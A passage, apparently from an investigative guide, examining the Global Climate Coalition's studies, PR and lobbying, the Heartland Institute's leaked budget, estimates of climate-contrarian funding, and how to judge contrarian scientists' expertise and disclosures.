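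Santer did lose most of a summer's research to the dispute, and the accusation kept circulating after it was rebutted. In late 1997 an anti-Kyoto website that the coalition co-sponsored still carried the claim that someone had modified the chapter "so as to change the tone". The site also cited research attributing up to 71% of recent temperature changes to the sun, although the coalition's own primer had found the solar theory unconvincing in 1995. This time the public claim came after the private assessment. But the coalition was one of the site's 35 sponsors, and the site also cited newer studies than the primer's drafters had reviewed.

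### Commissioning studies of the cost

The coalition released its first economic study in July 1989, a month after its founding, warning that cutting emissions by 20% would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. The most widely quoted estimates, however, came from the consulting firm Charles River Associates, whose work Brulle lists among the studies the coalition sponsored. In *Weaponizing economics*, the historian Benjamin Franta (2021) names the API as the firm's main client and says a carmakers' association paid for one report in 1997. Both associations supported the coalition's campaigns, but the coalition itself may not have paid for the firm's work. Franta has an interest too, since he has worked as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits.

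He explains how the firm reached the figures in its 1997 study. The economists first projected that without a climate policy, emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030. They then imposed a limit, such as returning to 1990 levels by 2010, and treated the gap between the two paths as the cut that countries would have to make. They assumed that people would make most of this cut by using less energy, not by switching to cleaner sources. To find how far energy prices would have to rise, they used elasticities of substitution, which measure how readily people replace one input (here energy, labour or capital) with another when its price changes. Finally, they divided the total cost by the carbon avoided, which gave an implied price of $200 to $350 per ton of carbon in 2010, rising to $430 to $580 in 2030.

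The price could not rise forever, because at some point clean energy would be cheaper. The economists set that point at six times the cost of fossil fuel, or four times if clean energy turned out cheaper than expected. They kept it fixed by assuming no further technical progress, an assumption that matters more the longer the period modelled.

The cost analyses also left out the benefits of limiting warming. A study of costs alone can help a government choose between two ways of reaching the same target, but it can't show whether the target is worth reaching. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, later told Franta that he still thought the analyses were sound but regretted not being able to tell "the whole story". He also thought the API knew that such a model would always show a cost. His colleague David Montgomery defended the estimates before Congress in 1997, arguing that they were if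 anything too low because the model assumed efficient policies, which governments rarely adopt. This is a reasonable argument about costs, but it doesn't address the missing benefits.

The clearest misuse came when other people quoted the studies. In 1991 Montgomery had estimated that a 20% cut in emissions would lower US national product by 1.7% by 2020. In a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, O'Keefe cited the firm as saying it could fall by 2% within the 1990s. The API had paid for the study, as the firm's report acknowledged, but O'Keefe called the firm "an economics research organization" and did not mention the payment. In 1997 Senator Chuck Hagel quoted the firm's figures on the Senate floor, again without naming the sponsor.

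### Public relations

In the autumn of 1992 E. Bruce Harrison, a public relations man who had worked for pesticide and tobacco companies, pitched for the coalition's account, worth about half a million dollars a year. Two members of his team described the campaign in the BBC's *The audacious PR plot that seeded doubt about climate change*. The firm planned to pay sceptics about $1,500 for each newspaper article and to arrange tours of local radio and television stations. Don Rheem, one of the two team members, had studied ecology and worked as an environmental journalist. He said his job was to find voices outside the mainstream and "give those voices a stage". Franta lists Rheem, who worked in public relations and was not a climatologist, as the author of the "Scientific Cleansing" memo, the coalition's critique of Santer's chapter.

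Rheem told the BBC that journalists were already looking for contrarians, that the science of the 1990s was too uncertain to justify drastic action, and that he saw no "pernicious intent" to halt all progress. Many of the sceptics have denied that industry money affected their views. They may well be right, since Harrison's firm chose people who already held the views it wanted.

The Global Climate Coalition's *Communications Program* (1995), a plan for its board, records how the message changed after a UN conference in Berlin agreed to negotiate binding limits. The planners judged that economic consequences would attract more attention than scientific uncertainty, "especially if the economic stakes can be made apparent" to ordinary people. Congress had no climate bill before it, they noted, so the coalition would have to create interest. They proposed to pick at most ten regions, profile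 the local employers and media, and recruit business leaders to sign letters and brief editors. Members of Congress would then hear what sounded like their constituents' own worries. Paying a firm to arrange this is astroturfing, even if the business leaders believed what they said.

The largest campaign began in September 1997, three months before the Kyoto conference, when the coalition and its allies set up the Global Climate Information Project. It ran about $13 million of advertising with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work." The Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads* preserves the scripts. In one, a narrator warns a man filling his car that the treaty would force the US to cut energy use by more than 20% and could add fifty cents to a gallon of petrol. The fifty cents matches the low end of a range that Mobil had published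 from the Charles River study. The energy claim follows only if cutting emissions means cutting energy use, which the economists assumed but the treaty did not require.

In a second advertisement, the coalition complained that 132 of 166 countries were exempt. Developing countries did not have binding targets, and the fairness of that was a legitimate political question. Much of the coalition's most expensive campaign was therefore about cost and fairness, while doubt about the science appeared mostly on the website.

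### Lobbying at home and at the UN

From its earliest appearances before Congress, the coalition argued that the science was uncertain and the cost high, and in 1990 it added that developing countries should join any agreement. At Rio in 1992 it pressed for those countries to cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle believes it chose this condition because developing countries would refuse, which would rule out binding limits. The treaty signed at Rio contained no binding limits, and the coalition urged the Senate to approve it. In 1993 the coalition lobbied the Clinton administration to rely on voluntary measures, and the administration did so.

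The coalition sent 25 delegates to Berlin in 1995 but failed to stop governments from agreeing to negotiate binding limits. At the IPCC's Madrid meeting that November, Saudi Arabia led the objections to Santer's chapter. According to Edwards and Schneider, the Saudi delegates often objected soon after receiving notes from the coalition's representative. Schneider, who was there, doesn't report what was in the notes.

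After the US came out for binding targets in July 1996, the coalition concentrated on the Senate. O'Keefe later recalled meeting weekly with members of Congress in 1997, and working with Senators Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, and Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, on a resolution setting conditions for any climate treaty.

Brulle says that none of the four activities was unusual. Most industries lobby, advertise and pay for research. The coalition's conduct is suspect where it hid a sponsor or made a scientific claim that its own advisers had found unconvincing.

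### Why companies left

BP left in October 1996, saying that policy should be considered once the link between greenhouse gases and warming could no longer be discounted, without waiting for conclusive proof. Shell, a founding member, left in 1998. Ford followed in 1999, and in a 2001 report it admitted that it had earlier "questioned the science of climate change" and said it had changed its mind because of the scientific consensus. The coalition blamed Ford's departure on "a campaign of misinformation by fringe environmental groups". Nine corporations left between 1996 and 2000, five of them oil companies.

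Companies also left partly because of outside pressure. Shareholders filed resolutions, and the environmental group Ozone Action campaigned for companies to quit. Membership had appealed to companies partly because it kept their brands out of the argument, but by then it put their reputations at risk. One coalition official, however, told Brulle that many firms thought the US would never ratify Kyoto and turned their attention elsewhere.

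The coalition stayed active after BP left, and its spending peaked at over $2 million the following year. Later departures did more damage, and in March 2000 it reorganised to admit only trade associations. A company could then give up its own membership while still being represented by an association that belonged to the coalition. An investigator should therefore check whether a company that leaves a coalition also leaves the coalition's member associations. The coalition stopped work in the summer of 2001 and announced its end the following January.

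### Did it change policy?

In July 1997 the Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. Senators declared that they would not support a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The resolution had no legal force, but negotiators could see from it that the Senate would probably reject the treaty they were about to agree on.

The evidence supports little more than Brulle's claim that the coalition's effort "contributed" to the vote. Part of that evidence is O'Keefe's own account, and a lobbyist has good reason to claim a victory. The unanimity also makes a decisive role unlikely. At least 48 of the 95 senators would have had to vote the other way for the resolution to fail, and it is hard to believe that the coalition had swayed that many. The $13 million campaign cannot explain the result because it began two months later, although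 the coalition had run its own advertisement in the *New York Times* in June, according to Inside Climate News (2018).

Stopping the treaty itself was easier, because ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate and 34 opponents can block it. The coalition mattered most if, without it, Kyoto could have found 67 supporters. Several other obstacles stood in the way:

- **Unions.** Three unions in the AFL-CIO, the main US labour federation, sponsored the 1997 campaign, including the mine workers. They had jobs to protect and influence with Democrats, whom an oil lobby would have found harder to win over.
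- **Cost.** The White House put the annual cost of its climate plan at $7 billion to $12 billion, and Charles River Associates put the cost of the treaty at about $100 billion. An administration that wanted the treaty had its own reasons to find it cheap, but even its figure gave senators something to object to.
- **The exemption.** Vice President Al Gore himself said, on the day governments approved the Kyoto text, that the administration would not submit it to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries.

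These explanations aren't entirely separate from the coalition's influence, because it had spent years promoting two of them. Hagel used an industry-funded estimate to argue that the treaty would cost too much. But any senator could read about the exemption in the negotiating terms, and that alone would probably have denied Kyoto the 67 votes it needed. The resolution dealt with cost and fairness, so the vote is poor evidence that senators had come to doubt the science.

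The other well-known piece of evidence is a State Department briefing for a meeting with the coalition on 21 June 2001, three months after President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto. In it, an official suggested telling the visitors that "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." This is better evidence than a lobbyist's boast because it comes from the government. But officials wrote the line to please their guests, and it doesn't show how much the coalition's input mattered. By 2001 the Senate had made ratification so unlikely that Bush gave up little by rejecting the treaty.

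Harrison's firm claimed still more in a promotional page, which the online archive Climate Files has published as *One pager from E. Bruce Harrison's PR company, undated*. The firm took credit for turning press coverage around, for influencing the 1993 debate over energy taxes and for Clinton's voluntary plan. Franta credits the defeat of the energy tax to a different group, which the API and its allies had set up. Several organisations were working for the same result, so each could claim credit for it afterwards. Climate bills also kept failing after the coalition disbanded, including one that died in the Senate in 2010.

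### What the records can and cannot settle

Membership lists can show who belonged to the coalition and roughly when. Brulle compiled them mostly from the coalition's own submissions to Congress and from press reports. If a member was missing from the lists for up to two years and then reappeared, he assumed it had never left. The lists don't show who made the decisions, and Brulle writes that the distribution of power inside the coalition remains unknown.

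Minutes are better for tracing how a claim came about. In 1996 two Exxon scientists briefed the science committee on climate and health, and one recommended finding scientists with "diverse" views. The committee then looked for a spokesman with a medical degree. It apparently found none, so it hired a think tank, the American Council on Science and Health, to write a paper, with the committee having editorial discretion over the final copy. In 1997 the think tank published a report on the same subject that called the health effects of warming hypothetical and disclosed no corporate funding. The Climate Investigations Center has not found the version delivered to the coalition, so it infers from the subject and timing that the two are the same. The inference is strong, but a final draft or an invoice would settle the question.

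The coalition's budgets are the part of the record most likely to mislead, because its tax returns leave out most of the money. There are no separate accounts before 1994, because the manufacturers' association was paying. The coalition's recorded spending over its whole life comes to $8.3 million. The 1997 advertising campaign alone cost more than that, but it ran through another organisation. Six outside donors also helped to pay for the $630,000 communications programme of 1994–95.

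Brulle found no evidence of a significant publicity campaign in 1998, when members were unwilling to pay for one. But the Climate Investigations Center's *Unfair.org Television Ads 1998* describes commercials opposing the treaty that were made after governments had agreed to it. One reused footage from the 1997 campaign. The commercials directed viewers to a website that the archivists could find no trace of.

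## Tracing think tanks and their money: Heartland and the wider network

The think tanks that had opposed climate limits alongside the Global Climate Coalition continued their work after the coalition disbanded. Robert Brulle said in Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* that their staff publish books, testify to Congress, give speeches, write opinion pieces and serve as newspaper sources. This work costs less than a television campaign and can continue for decades as long as it has funding.

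It is harder for outsiders to learn who funds a think tank than who funded the coalition, because the coalition was a membership organisation. Most US think tanks are charities, whose public tax returns show their income and spending but not their donors' names. Private foundations must list the grants they make, so researchers search the foundations' records for grants to think tanks. They usually can't trace money given directly by individuals or companies.

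Hall, Loy and Brulle found three clusters in the climate countermovement: conservative think tanks, oil and gas trade associations, and trade associations for utilities, coal and manufacturing. The think tanks vary in size and scope. The Marshall Institute was a small group built around a few physicists. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which fights many kinds of regulation, employed the campaigner Myron Ebell, whom the American Sociological Association lists among the influential opponents of climate action. The Cato Institute is a much larger libertarian organisation that works on issues from taxes to drug laws. The Heartland Institute is the best one to examine because its internal budget became public.

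### Heartland and its leaked budget

Heartland opened in Chicago in 1984 to promote free markets. In the 1990s it took money from the cigarette company Philip Morris and disputed the dangers of second-hand smoke. It also campaigned against smoking bans and tobacco taxes, and presented this campaign as a defence of smokers' freedom.

Climate later became Heartland's best-known subject. In 2008 it held the first of its international conferences for people who reject mainstream climate science. The same year it published the first report of the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), which the contrarian physicist Fred Singer had set up. The NIPCC imitates the IPCC's name and format, but Heartland paid for it, whereas governments nominate the IPCC's authors and approve its summaries line by line. Heartland also mailed a book about disagreement among climate scientists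 to thousands of schoolteachers. *Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021) opens with Senator Sheldon Whitehouse holding up that book at a congressional hearing and asking, without getting an answer, who had paid for it.

Heartland opened a branch for Britain and Europe in December 2024. The following month, the *Guardian* reported that Heartland had been working with right-wing members of the European Parliament to campaign against environmental policies.

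In February 2012 an anonymous "Heartland insider" emailed six documents to 15 journalists and bloggers. Heartland would not say which parts were accurate, so the Associated Press checked for itself. In *Leaks show group's climate efforts*, Borenstein (2012) reports that a contractor, a former television weatherman, a Chicago politician and two corporate donors all confirmed the passages about themselves. Nobody the agency contacted said the budget or fundraising documents were wrong.

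According to these papers, one man, listed only as "Anonymous Donor", had given Heartland $14.26 million in six years, 42% of its $33.9 million revenue. Insurance companies had given more than $2 million and tobacco interests nearly half a million. Heartland planned to pay David Wojick, the contractor, $100,000 for school materials presenting climate science as still in dispute. It also wanted to raise $88,000 for the weatherman's temperature website. The campaign group Oil Change International identified $388,000 for a team working against the IPCC's findings. These three projects total $576,000, about a tenth of Heartland's average yearly revenue. That total excludes conferences and general staff time.

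Wojick said he wanted children to learn about "one of the greatest scientific debates in history". But in 2012 scientists were no longer debating whether humans were warming the planet, so the lessons would have misinformed pupils whether or not he believed what he said.

Heartland's papers showed little oil money, and The Week's *The 'secret, corporate-funded' plan to make Americans doubt climate change* pointed out that they contained no evidence of gifts from the big listed oil companies. At least for those years, the papers are therefore consistent with a think tank that depended on one rich man, whose reasons outsiders couldn't check, and not with the common picture of an oil industry mouthpiece.

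### Deception and a disputed memo

The insider was Peter Gleick, a water and climate scientist who ran the Pacific Institute in California. He had posed as a Heartland board member and persuaded an employee to email him the board's papers. Scientific American's *Scientist Says He Lied to Obtain Documents from Climate Skeptic Group* reports that he apologized for "a serious lapse" of ethics. Gleick said someone had mailed him a memo on Heartland's climate strategy, and he had tricked Heartland to check it. He denied writing the memo or altering anything.

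The Heartland Institute (2012) called the memo "a total fake" and demanded that websites remove all the documents. It also apologised to its donors, many of whom it had promised anonymity. In a later statement that appears in Business Insurance's *Environmentalist Gleick admits to soliciting Heartland materials*, Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, said many commentators had concluded that Gleick was the memo's most likely author.

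The memo's figure for Koch funding is a good reason to distrust it. DeSmog's *Heartland Institute Exposed* (2012), from a site that campaigns against climate denial, quotes the memo's claim that the Charles G. Koch Foundation gave Heartland $200,000 in 2011. The Charles Koch Foundation (2012) replied that it had given $25,000, for research on health care, and nothing else in more than a decade. The other papers support the foundation's figure of $25,000 for 2011 and show $200,000 as the amount Heartland hoped to receive in 2012. Someone who confused the two years could easily have produced the memo's figure, but a Heartland executive should have known better. This doesn't identify the author, but it is enough to set the memo aside. The budget doesn't depend on the memo, because people named in the budget confirmed it independently.

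### The billboard and the sponsors who left

That May, Heartland put up a digital billboard near Chicago with a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with mail bombs. The caption had him saying he still believed in global warming. Heartland removed the billboard after 24 hours. Bast called it an "experiment" meant to "turn the tables" on climate campaigners, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Institute's digital billboards make bombastic comparisons*.

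The drinks company Diageo and the insurer State Farm withdrew their funding. General Motors had already done so over Heartland's position on climate. Mongabay (2012) put the cost of losing all three at about $180,000 for the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (2012) reports that another insurer, USAA, followed. The full loss was probably much larger, since SEJ's *Heartland Faces a Mutiny Amid Furor Over Billboard Campaign* reports that a group of departing insurers and their trade associations had given over $1 million in two years. Goldenberg's *Heartland Institute In Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* recounts that Bast admitted a financial crisis at that year's climate conference and partly blamed his own financial management.

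The insurers had been paying for work on federal insurance reform, and they left because of the climate campaign. So a list of Heartland's corporate donors is a poor guide to who wanted its climate work. Heartland also continued that work after losing money over it, which is hard to explain if its staff were just saying what their corporate sponsors wanted. However, the anonymous donor may have wanted the climate work.

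### Why "$900 million a year on denial" is wrong

The best-known figure for the wider network comes from Brulle's 2014 paper *Institutionalizing delay*. His employer, Drexel University, summarises the method in a press release, *Not Just the Koch Brothers*. He listed 118 organisations that opposed climate action and found financial data for 91 of them. He matched those 91 to 5,299 grants from 140 foundations, worth $558 million between 2003 and 2010. The 91 organisations had a combined income of just over $900 million a year.

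Newspapers reported the $900 million as a budget for climate denial. The *Guardian*'s original headline had conservative groups spending $1 billion a year to fight climate action, which Goldenberg's *Climate change denial funded by 'dark money'* softened to "up to $1bn". An article in The Conversation described the $900 million as corporate funding.

The $900 million was the organisations' income, not their spending, and it covered everything they did. *Climate Dollars*, a 2017 rebuttal from the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank on Brulle's list, gives the example of a group that raises $1 million, saves $100,000, spends $1,000 on climate and uses the rest for other causes. Brulle's total would include the whole $1 million. One rural electricity cooperative in Colorado accounted for over a fifth of the money. The total also included membership dues, investment income and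 gifts from individuals, so it doesn't measure corporate funding. The foundation grants that Brulle traced made up only about 8% of the $7.2 billion the groups received over the eight years.

Brulle had warned that not all the income went to climate work, so the misreading was mostly the journalists' fault. But the press release made it an easy mistake by saying that conservative foundations had "bank-rolled denial".

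Brulle and colleagues later tried to estimate the climate share. They reviewed 508 organisations, kept 128 and collected more than 615,000 documents from their websites. A topic model, which is a program that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, picked out the documents mainly about climate or energy. For each organisation and year they then calculated

climate spending = (climate and energy documents ÷ all documents) × total spending

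A group that spent $10 million and devoted 8% of its documents to these subjects would count as spending $800,000 on them. By this method, the whole network spent $36 million a year between 2003 and 2018, with a peak of $57 million in 2012.

| Estimate | Groups and years | Yearly total | Part spent on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brulle (2014) | 91 groups, 2003–10 | Just over $900 million income | No estimate |
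| Capital Research Center | The same 91, 2010 | $1.34 billion spending | At most 5–6%, or $67–80 million, on climate science |
| Brulle and colleagues | 128 groups, 2003–18 | $616 million contributions | $36 million on climate and energy |

The two sides now roughly agree on the share. Brulle's team put it at about 8% (though $36 million is nearer 6% of $616 million), and the think tank put it at 5 to 6% at most. The think tank's dollar estimate is higher because it kept Brulle's original list, which included trade associations and the cooperative.

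The $36 million estimate is still rough. The formula treats every web page as equally expensive, and a page about energy isn't necessarily misleading. The newer list also leaves out trade associations, which paid for some of the most expensive campaigns. But $36 million is a far better estimate than $900 million, which is 25 times as large.

### Donor-advised funds and the unidentified 74%

Donor-advised funds make tracing even harder, because their public records list recipients but not donors. The donor takes the tax deduction and recommends a recipient. Conservatives mostly use Donors Trust and its sister, Donors Capital Fund.

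Brulle's 2014 study reported that ExxonMobil's foundation and the foundations of the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business, gave heavily from 2003 to 2007 and then stopped making traceable gifts. Over the same period, grants from Donors Trust rose to about a quarter of all traceable foundation money. The timing is consistent with Exxon and the Kochs giving secretly through Donors Trust, as many readers concluded, but also with those two cutting back while other donors gave more. Only the fund's private records could settle the question. The claim that the Kochs' traceable giving stopped was also too broad, since one of their foundations openly gave Heartland $25,000 in 2011.

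In the larger study, donor-advised funds appear important but not dominant. Brulle and colleagues traced 49,354 grants, worth $2.65 billion, from 3,787 foundations. Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund supplied 13.7% of that money. By 2018 donor-advised funds as a whole supplied 18%. The top 1% of grant makers, about 38 foundations, provided 67% of the money.

They also report that 74% of all contributions came from "completely unidentified sources". Foundation grants made up the other 26%, so the unidentified part is everything that didn't come from a foundation in their data. It would include a secret million-dollar gift from a coal company as well as a retired teacher's $20 cheque, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the money could be small donations. The 74% therefore reflects how little the law requires these groups to disclose and doesn't measure how much anyone is hiding.

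### Mapping the network

Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, mapped the network through people and texts. He identified 164 organisations that had promoted contrarian views and 4,556 individuals with ties to them, including board members and people with looser connections. He also collected everything the organisations had written about climate change from 1993 to 2013, a total of 40,785 texts. Two papers based on these data appeared online a week apart in November 2015 and in print the following year.

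For Farrell (2015), in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, two organisations were linked if they shared a person. He measured each one's position by its betweenness, which is high for an organisation that connects others:

betweenness of X = sum, over every pair of other organisations, of (shortest routes through X ÷ all shortest routes)

If two think tanks are connected only through X, X scores 1 for that pair. If there are two equally short routes and X is on one of them, it scores 0.5.

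Organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations scored significantly higher. Neither the amount they received nor their total assets made a significant difference. Farrell concludes that a financial tie marked entry into an inner circle. But the donors may have picked groups that were already well connected, which would produce the same correlation.

He then compared the organisations' texts with newspaper articles, presidential statements and speeches in Congress. The method, called latent semantic analysis, reduces each text to a list of numbers reflecting its themes. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists:

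cos(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

As a simplified example, suppose one text uses "uncertain" three times and "cost" once, and another does the reverse. Their word counts are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 6. Each list has length √10, so the similarity is 6 ÷ (√10 × √10), or 0.6. Two texts that used these words in identical proportions would score 1.

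The texts' average similarity to the news stayed between about 0.15 and 0.25 and tended to rise. Their similarity to presidents' words also rose, but there was no discernible rise in similarity to the language of Congress, where climate bills failed. Texts from organisations with ExxonMobil or Koch money resembled the news more closely, even after Farrell allowed for the organisations' type, assets, age and place in the network. The type of organisation mattered more. In his fullest model, a corporate tie added 3.3 points to the similarity score, compared with 4.3 for being a think tank and 8.0 for being an advocacy group.

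Farrell calls this influence, but the method can't establish that, because reporters and think tanks respond to the same events, and an article that refutes a Heartland report will share much of the report's vocabulary.

In the companion paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Farrell ran a topic model on the contrarian texts alone. Groups with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising material, and they emphasised different themes, such as the supposed benefits of carbon dioxide. This is more useful to an investigator because it connects funding to content, but it doesn't show whether the money changed what the groups wrote or went to groups that already wrote that way.

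### Linking donors to particular claims

A text about climate models could praise them or attack them, so its topic alone doesn't show its position. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, trained a program to recognise specific claims, using paragraphs that people had already sorted into categories such as "it's not us" and "solutions won't work". They then compared each think tank's claims with the share of its money that came from the ten best-connected donors in Brulle's 2014 data, including Donors Trust.

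Think tanks that got more of their funding from these ten donors devoted a larger share of their arguments to attacking climate science and scientists. With an extra 10 percentage points of funding from the ten, that share was about 4 points higher, the share outright denying warming, its human cause or its harm was 2 points higher, and the share opposing climate policies was 6 points lower. The changes cancel out because the three shares add up to 100%.

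This is the most specific link between money and message in the funding research, but funding data existed for only 14 think tanks, so one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the pattern. The link still suggests that the ten donors weren't just supporting free-market economics, because the think tanks they favoured would then probably have concentrated on the cost of climate policy.

In the oldest of these counts, Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008) examined 141 books, published between 1972 and 2005, that promoted scepticism about environmental problems in general, not only climate change. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* recounts that 130 of them, or 92%, had links to conservative think tanks. A link to a think tank doesn't make a book wrong, but the count shows that books readers might have taken for the work of 130 independent critics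 came largely from one political movement.

### The think tanks' defence

Their defenders make three main arguments. The most persuasive is that they mean what they say. Free-market groups opposed regulation long before anyone worried about the climate, and emission limits are regulation on a very large scale. Their critics largely accept this. *Merchants of Doubt* treats ideology as the main motive, and *Foundations of climate change denial*, a 2025 paper, describes far-right activists looking for a new agenda after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. (The Marshall Institute had already published its first attack on climate science by then.)

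They also say that environmental groups have more money. Capital Research Center calculates that these groups took in $4.6 billion in 2014, against $1.7 billion for the groups on Brulle's list. It also cites a 2011 report by Matthew Nisbet, then at American University, which found that environmental groups had $1.7 billion in revenue in 2009 and their opponents had $907 million. Brulle objected that much of the environmental money went on buying land, maintaining trails and running the Bronx Zoo. He was right, but as Capital Research Center points out, the same objection applies to his own $900 million figure.

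Nisbet had separated out climate and energy work, on which environmental groups spent $394 million and their opponents $259 million. The opponents' total is far above $36 million, partly because it includes industry associations, which were then fighting a climate bill in Congress. Environmental groups still spent about one and a half times as much. That is good evidence against the idea that industry simply outspent them, but it doesn't bear on whether what the think tanks published was true.

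The third argument is that donors follow opinions instead of creating them. Capital Research Center discloses that ExxonMobil and Koch-related foundations have supported it. It says Exxon stopped about a decade before the center published *Climate Dollars*, so the center was still attacking climate scientists' allies without Exxon's money.

Even if all three arguments are correct, the doubt may still be manufactured, because someone who sincerely hates regulation can promote doubts about climate models solely to prevent it. Sponsors can also matter without changing what dissenters believe, because their money helps honest dissenters reach far more people.

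### Telling bought opinion from sponsored conviction

Timing is the best first check on whether a donor bought a think tank's opinion. If the think tank was already disputing climate science before its first relevant grant, the donor didn't buy the opinion. If the position appeared or hardened soon after the grant, the case that the donor bought it is stronger, especially if nothing else had changed. Some of the data for this test exist. Brulle compiled funding year by year, and Coan and colleagues have dated claims from 1998 to 2020, so a researcher could compare each think tank's claims before and after a large donor arrived or left, although fourteen think tanks are too few for a firm answer.

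Such a comparison would also have to account for political events. Coan and colleagues found that think tanks stepped up their warnings about the cost of climate policy when a bill appeared in Congress and again before a vote. Donors may well give more at those times too, so money and output could rise together without either causing the other.

Another test is to look for issues where the sponsor's interests conflict with the think tank's principles. A consistent free-market group should oppose subsidies for coal as well as for wind. If it stops criticising coal subsidies after a coal company gives it money, the gift is a likely explanation. By contrast, scholars at the American Enterprise Institute have argued for a carbon tax, although the institute is one of the three largest recipients of grants in the network.

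Grant agreements and editorial correspondence would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. Such records revealed that the Global Climate Coalition had editorial discretion over the health paper it commissioned. Think tanks rarely publish them, and Brulle and colleagues found that most grant records contain no meaningful information about what the money was for. The insurers' million dollars to Heartland would look like payment for climate denial if its purpose were unknown.

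## Judging contrarian scientists and measuring how far their claims travelled

Think tanks and trade associations needed scientists to speak for them, and a few contrarians did much of this work. Their dissent is not evidence against them. James Hansen also said things in 1988 that most of his colleagues would not, so an investigator needs tests that a sincere dissenter can pass.

### Five careers compared

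The same questions are useful for judging everyone. Has the person worked on the question in dispute, and published on it where specialists could check the results? Who paid them, and did they disclose the funding? What did they do when specialists rejected one of their claims? Have they also taken part in unrelated disputes, each time on the side of an industry facing regulation?

| Scientist | Expertise and record | Funding and disclosure | Response to refutation | Other disputes |
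|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick Seitz | Physics of solids; no climate research | Ran a research programme for R. J. Reynolds | Stood by his accusation against Ben Santer | Second-hand smoke, ozone loss |
| Fred Singer | Atmospheric and space physics; few climate papers late in his career | Tobacco money through a think tank; $5,000 a month in Heartland's leaked 2012 budget | Moved from denying the warming to calling it natural | Second-hand smoke, acid rain, ozone loss |
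| Patrick Michaels | Climatology; dozens of papers | Coal and electricity money; asked a court in 2007 to keep his clients' names secret | Defended a misleading graph | Mostly climate |
| Richard Lindzen | Atmospheric physics; over 200 papers; an IPCC lead author | Told a court in 2018 of about $30,000 from the coal company Peabody and $25,000 a year from Cato | Admitted errors and published a revised paper | Mostly climate |
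| Willie Soon | Aerospace engineering; papers on the sun and climate | Over $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests, often undisclosed | Kept defending a 2003 paper that led several of the journal's editors to resign | Polar bears, mercury pollution |

Lindzen is the hardest of the five to dismiss. In 2001 he proposed that high tropical clouds shrink as the sea warms, letting more heat escape into space and keeping global warming mild. Other scientists could test this, and most of those who did found the effect too weak to cancel much of the warming. He later said the mistakes in a related 2009 paper were embarrassing, and published a corrected version with a similar conclusion. Most of this work is what Seth Baum calls intellectual scepticism, although Lindzen also wrote newspaper articles and spoke at Heartland's conferences, which had a political aim.

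Seitz is nearly the opposite case. He had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, so readers had reason to trust him, but nothing in his research had prepared him to judge Santer's chapter.

Michaels falls in between. He was a trained climatologist who accepted that humans were warming the planet and expected the warming to be modest. But in 1998 he showed Congress only the highest of Hansen's three 1988 scenarios and said the forecast had failed. Hansen had called the middle scenario the most plausible, and it had proved much more accurate. Hansen had also described the highest one as "business as usual", so Michaels had a reason to include it, but he should have shown the other two as well.

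### Soon's undisclosed funding

Willie Soon worked part-time at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics and argued that the sun, more than carbon dioxide, drives the climate. In February 2015 campaigners released documents about his grants, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the *New York Times*, as quoted by Grist, he had accepted more than $1.2 million from the fossil fuel industry over a decade. He had not disclosed this in at least 11 papers since 2008, and in at least eight cases he appeared to have broken the journal's rules. Physics Today's *Climate skeptic under investigation for allegedly failing to disclose funding sources* (2015) gives a higher figure, more than $1.5 million, which goes back to 2001 and includes money from a conservative foundation.

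About $409,000 came from the electricity firm Southern Company, according to a *Nature* report on BioEd Online. In his annual reports to the firm, Soon listed journal papers as "deliverables". The word shows that the firm was paying for work that included those papers, which a disclosure would have told readers. It doesn't show that Southern Company chose his conclusions, because researchers often list papers when they report to a funder. A proposal to the Charles G. Koch Foundation is also ambiguous. Inside Climate News' *Willie Soon Out of Headlines, but Still in the Crosshairs* reports that Soon said his work could serve "informed public policy making". Greenpeace took this to mean lobbying, but the foundation had told the Harvard-Smithsonian center that nobody would use the grant to influence legislation.

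In a statement that Heartland released, Soon said money had never motivated his research. He said he had followed what he understood to be normal practice in his field and would gladly disclose more if everyone else had to. He was partly right, since journals' rules varied, but some of his papers appeared in journals that required disclosure. In at least two cases, his co-authors acknowledged some funding while he did not mention his energy funding. The *Journal of Climate* later amended a 2009 article to disclose it (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2015).

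The Smithsonian then required its researchers to disclose the source of any grant of $10,000 or more. Within days Soon had a new grant from Donors Trust, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, so the rule did not reveal the original donor.

The missing disclosures don't prove that Soon's theory about the sun is wrong. Other scientists rejected it for separate reasons, including that the sun had not grown brighter since about 1980 while the Earth kept warming. An investigator should judge a scientist's disclosures and claims separately, because a scientist can disclose everything and still be wrong.

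### How a few people came to look like many

In 1998 a small private institute in Oregon mailed American scientists a petition against the Kyoto Protocol. Seitz wrote the covering letter and mentioned his past presidency of the National Academy. The mailing included an article, co-written by Soon, in the typeface and layout of the Academy's journal. The Academy responded that it had nothing to do with the petition and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the article.

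The organisers eventually counted 31,487 signatures. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign. By the organisers' own figures, 10,102 signatories were engineers and 3,046 had trained in medicine. Only 39 listed climatology and 112 listed atmospheric science, together about 0.5% of the total. More than ten million Americans had suitable degrees, so about 0.3% of those eligible signed.

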